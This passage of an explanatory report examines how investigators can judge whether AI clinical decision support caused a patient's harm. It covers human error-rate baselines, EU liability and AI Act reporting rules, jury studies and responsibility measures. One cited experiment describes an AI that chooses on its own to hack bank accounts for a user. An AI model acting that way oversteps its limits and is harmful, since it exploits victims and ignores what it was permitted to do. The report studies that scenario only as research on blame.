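For the man sent home with a clot, the finding might read as follows, with invented figures:

> The software wrongly rated the patient's risk of a clot as low. The doctor read the rating at 14:06 and discharged him at 14:17 without ordering a scan. The rating was a contributing factor in the discharge, but the evidence does not establish whether she would have discharged him without it. The relevant comparison is with the same doctors working the same shift without a rating. Over two years, doctors read a wrong "low" rating for 50 patients with clots and sent 20 of them (40%) home without a scan. Nobody measured how often they would have done so without the rating. Twenty emergency doctors from other hospitals each read 10 of these patients' files with the rating removed, and chose discharge in 44 of 200 readings (22%). Allowing for sampling error and for the difference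 between reading a file and working a shift, the unaided rate could plausibly be from 15% to 35%. Records of doctors' decisions before they saw the rating would have narrowed this range, but the hospital did not keep them. The probability that the rating made the difference is at least 63% if the unaided rate is 15%, at least 50% if it is 20% (the break-even value), at least 45% if it is 22%, and at least 13% if it is 35%. Good evidence of an unaided rate below 20%, or a draft order for a scan, would support a finding that the rating was probably a but-for cause. An unaided rate of 40% or more, or proof that the doctor had settled on discharge before she read the rating, would remove the basis for calling it a contributing factor.

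The 40% is uncertain because it comes from only 50 patients. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from 28% to 54%, and the break-even value from 14% to 27%. A cautious investigator would want other evidence that false reassurance leads people to miss things, such as the experiment in which NHS readers missed about twice as many cancers after the AI had missed them.

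Shorter wordings tend to overstate the cause or omit it. "The AI's incorrect rating led to the discharge" states more than anyone knows. "The clinician remained responsible for the final decision" may be true, but it describes her role without explaining what caused the discharge.

### Who should bear the cost of a missing baseline

The injured man gets no clear answer from the model finding, because nobody measured the human error rate without AI support. People disagree about who should lose out when that rate is unknown.

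Some argue that no causal finding against an AI is fair without a human baseline, because doctors missed clots long before hospitals had software, and a false finding could lead a hospital to withdraw a tool that protects its other patients. The best reply is that an investigator only has to know whether the unaided error rate is below the break-even value, and case records sometimes make even that unnecessary. Declining to make a finding also isn't neutral, since it usually leaves the loss with the injured person, who couldn't have measured the human error rate.

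The other side holds that a hospital or maker that could have measured the rate shouldn't gain from failing to. It controlled the software, the logs and the launch date, and it would have a reason not to measure if ignorance protected it from blame. But a missing measurement is not evidence of what the doctor would have done. In the invented paired study, the software cut missed clots from 40 to 30, preventing 18 misses and introducing 8. If courts presumed that the software had caused every miss, its maker would pay for 30 misses when the software had caused only 8. Makers might then stop selling useful tools. A single hospital may also be unable to measure the rate of rare errors.

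Both replies are persuasive, largely because they address different questions. One is the factual question of whether the rating made the difference, which can't be settled without a baseline. The other is the policy question of who should pay when the facts can't be settled. An investigator can keep the two separate by reporting the uncertainty, then stating who could have measured the baseline and at what cost.

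A safety board should not presume anything against whoever failed to measure the human error rate. Under Annex 13, aviation boards don't assign liability, and naming a false cause could lead to the wrong fix. A board can call the rating a contributing factor and recommend that the hospital start measuring the error rate.

A court has to decide for one side. Douer and Meyer describe the general rule in civil cases, under which the court treats the more probable alternative as certain and awards damages in full or not at all. In the model case, an unaided rate of 19% would favour full compensation, while 21% could leave the man with nothing. When the outcome depends so heavily on a number nobody measured, it seems reasonable to put the burden on a party that could have measured it easily, but less so if the measurement would have taken tens of thousands of patients.

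A regulator can act without settling the individual case. It can ask for reports based on weaker evidence, look for a pattern across hospitals, and require the maker to measure the rate as a condition of keeping the product on sale.

### The EU's new liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, deals with part of this problem. It makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products, including software, whether or not the manufacturer was at fault. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but courts must presume some of this in certain situations:

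| Situation | What the court presumes |
| --- | --- |
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose | The product was defective |
| The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
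| Proof is excessively difficult, for instance because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

In the invented case, the fourth presumption could matter most. If the man proved that the software was defective, a court would probably presume that the defect caused his injury, because a missed clot is typical of software that wrongly rates risks as low. The maker would then have to show that the doctor would have sent him home anyway, which is hard without a baseline. But one wrong rating may not prove a defect, because even software that meets the standard people are entitled to expect will miss some clots.

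Under the Directive, the causal link runs from the defect to the damage, so the natural comparison is with software that wasn't defective. If sound software would have rated the man's risk as high, the court should arguably ask what the doctor would have done with that warning, rather than with no rating. The rate at which doctors miss clots after a correct "high" rating may then be more useful than the rate at which they miss them unaided.

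The disclosure rule covers only evidence that the defendant already has, so a maker that measured the unaided rate may have to disclose an unfavourable result, but one that never measured it has nothing to disclose. The last presumption may help a claimant when the maker never measured the rate. DataGuidance, a legal information service, explains that claimants don't have to describe an AI system's specific characteristics for a court to accept that proof is excessively difficult. But they still have to show that a causal link is likely, and the Directive doesn't define "likely". Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive* reports that a business group has asked the European Commission for guidance on the presumptions. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties",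 which may conflict with the Directive.

If a software defect and a doctor's mistake both caused the damage, the mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person. The Directive doesn't make a hospital liable merely for using the software, though a hospital that builds its own tool can count as a manufacturer.

As of December 5, 2026, none of this applies yet. The Directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after December 8. Older software generally stays under the old rules, but DataGuidance notes that a substantial modification, for example through an update, counts as a new release. EU countries must also pass their own laws by December 9. Less than four months before that deadline, a Reed Smith survey found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that the Austrian government had not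 sent a bill to parliament with five days to go. An injured person generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until national law implements it, so an investigator has to check the law of the country concerned.

The Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. The charger is a poor comparison for decision support, which causes harm through a person who accepts its advice.

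### Reporting under the AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, which it defines as incidents or malfunctions that "directly or indirectly" lead to death, serious harm to health or certain other harms. The word "indirectly" means the definition covers decision support, where a person makes a decision between the software's output and the harm.

The European Commission's draft guidance excludes incidents caused by wrong and unexpected use, but it includes reasonably foreseeable misuse. A doctor's excessive trust in a "low" rating should count as foreseeable, because there is so much evidence of automation bias. The provider has 15 days to report, or 10 if someone has died, but an incomplete first report is enough. Under the guidance, the hospital would have 24 hours to tell the provider, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). Nobody could measure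 an unaided error rate in that time. The incident in the model case may or may not meet even the draft's relaxed but-for test. A provider in doubt should report anyway, because an unnecessary report does little harm and several uncertain ones may reveal a pattern.

The duty has large exceptions. For AI that is a medical device, the draft limits the duty to infringements of fundamental rights, so an injury like the man's would normally be reportable under the rules for medical devices instead. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it wouldn't cover a strike like the one on Minab, even if an EU country had carried it out.

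It is unclear whether the duty already applies. In the amended text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), most of the Act applies from August 2, 2026, and the reporting duty is not among the parts that lawmakers postponed. But they did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now apply from dates in December 2027 and August 2028, the same dates that Latvia's central bank gives for the reporting duty. Because the duty covers only high-risk systems, it arguably applies to no systems until then.

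### How people assign blame

Jurors, managers and journalists will read an investigator's finding, and their judgements of blame may depend on which error rates it includes. The mock trials of radiologists mentioned earlier come from a study that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in NEJM AI in 2025. As Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes, more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions of the cases, with different information about the AI. The results for the brain bleed included:

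| What the jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
| --- | --- |
| The radiologist worked without AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI is always right, and are more sympathetic to radiologists once they learn that it isn't. The jurors received error rates only for the AI, so the study can't show how they would have reacted to the rate at which unaided radiologists miss such bleeds. That rate would have been a better guide to how hard the scan was to read.

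The radiologist's way of working also affects judgments of fault. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a follow-up with 282 participants in which the radiologist missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist had looked at the scan once, 75% found the radiologist at fault, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked twice. Looking twice also produces a record of unaided decisions if the first look comes before the AI's output.

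People may also judge a doctor more favourably for agreeing with the AI. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 2,808 people in the US and Germany to rate a fictional doctor whose patient was harmed after chemotherapy. When the AI recommended the standard dose, US laypeople rated the decision's reasonableness at 5.45 out of 7 if the doctor accepted the advice and 4.74 if the doctor rejected it. German physicians gave ratings of 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, ratings were similar whether the doctor accepted or rejected it. The researchers told participants that the doctor's decision had caused the harm, so the ratings concern only fault.

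Experiments suggest that people judge causation by more than what would have happened otherwise. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people about an AI that hacks bank accounts for a user. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, participants rated the AI 80 out of 100 as a cause and the user 51. When the user had ordered the hacking, they rated the AI 62 and the user 82. In the second case, participants thought the loss was about equally likely without the AI as without the user, yet they rated the user as much more of a cause and nearly twice as blameworthy.

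When the researchers reversed the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking, participants judged the human more of a cause. Adding a developer to the story lowered the causal ratings of the user but not of the AI. Hacking a bank is a deliberate crime, so the effects may not be the same size for a missed clot. But if readers of a report also let blame shape their view of causation, the investigator should state the comparison explicitly and put any judgement of fault in a separate section.

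### Why a causal share is not fault

Douer and Meyer offer a more formal way to divide responsibility between a person and a system. Of their three measures, the one for a single judgement came up earlier with the doctor and her rating. Another covers many decisions of the same kind. For two possible ratings and two possible decisions, Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give it as:

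human share = H(X|Y) / H(X)

H(X) is the entropy of the doctors' decisions, a measure of how unpredictable they are. H(X|Y) is how unpredictable they remain given the software's rating. A score of 1 means the rating gives no information about the decision, and 0 means it determines the decision.

The input is a table of ratings and decisions from a period in which neither the doctors nor the software changed much. For 1,000 invented patients, it might look like this:

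| | Doctor orders a scan | Doctor sends the patient home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "High" rating | 180 | 20 |
| "Low" rating | 80 | 720 |

The doctors' share is 0.57, but doctors and software respond to many of the same symptoms, so they would often agree even if the doctors never saw the rating. If the software ran with its ratings hidden and doctors agreed with 80% of its "high" ratings and 80% of its "low" ones, the formula would give 0.80, even though the ratings couldn't have influenced them. To interpret the 0.57, the investigator needs the score from a period when the ratings were hidden, which is another kind of human baseline.

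The remaining measure scores how reasonable one action was. It needs the probabilities that the person should have reached from all the available information, and a value for each outcome. The score is e raised to the power of the expected value of the chosen action minus that of the best one, so the best action scores 1. Suppose the chance of a clot is 5%, and the values are −40 for a missed clot and −1 for a scan. Sending the patient home has an expected value of −2, compared with −1 for the scan, so it scores e^−1, or 0.37. If the value of a missed clot were −20, both actions would score 1. The score therefore depends heavily on values that somebody has to choose.

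In two laboratory experiments, the 2019 version of the model accurately predicted both participants' measured share of responsibility and how responsible they felt. The exception was people who were poor at the task and had a much better system. They relied on the system less than they should have, and so took on more responsibility than was optimal under the model. Douer and Meyer conclude that putting a human in the loop doesn't guarantee a meaningful human contribution.

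None of these scores measures fault. Douer and Meyer distinguish causal responsibility from role responsibility, the duties that someone has been given. A doctor who approves every rating without reading the file has a causal share of zero, but approving without reading may be what she did wrong. If she instead examines the patient carefully and overrules the software for good reasons, her share is large, but she may be blameless even if the patient is harmed. A small human share also doesn't show that the software's maker was at fault, since the software may have performed as well as anyone could expect.

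### Records to keep before an incident

An operator can make the next investigation much easier by keeping these records for every case, or for a random sample if that would be too expensive:

- The software's version, inputs and full output, including in cases that go well, which supply the denominator.
- Whether and when the person saw the output.
- The person's provisional decision before seeing it.
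- What happened to the patient, with the same follow-up whether or not the AI was involved.
- The time available for the decision and the number of staff on duty.

Before launch, the operator should define what counts as an error and specify the comparison process. It should then run the software without showing staff its output, and save both that output and the decisions staff make unaided. After launch, the operator can withhold the output in a small random sample of cases if that is safe, and keep the results from periods when the software was out of service. It should also keep dated records of changes in staffing, guidelines and software settings.

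Such records might help people who sue the operator or maker, but they are also the best way to rebut a presumption that the software caused the harm. Claims under the Directive can generally arise for up to 10 years, so the operator's contract should require the vendor to keep a working copy of each version for at least that long and to let investigators rerun it.
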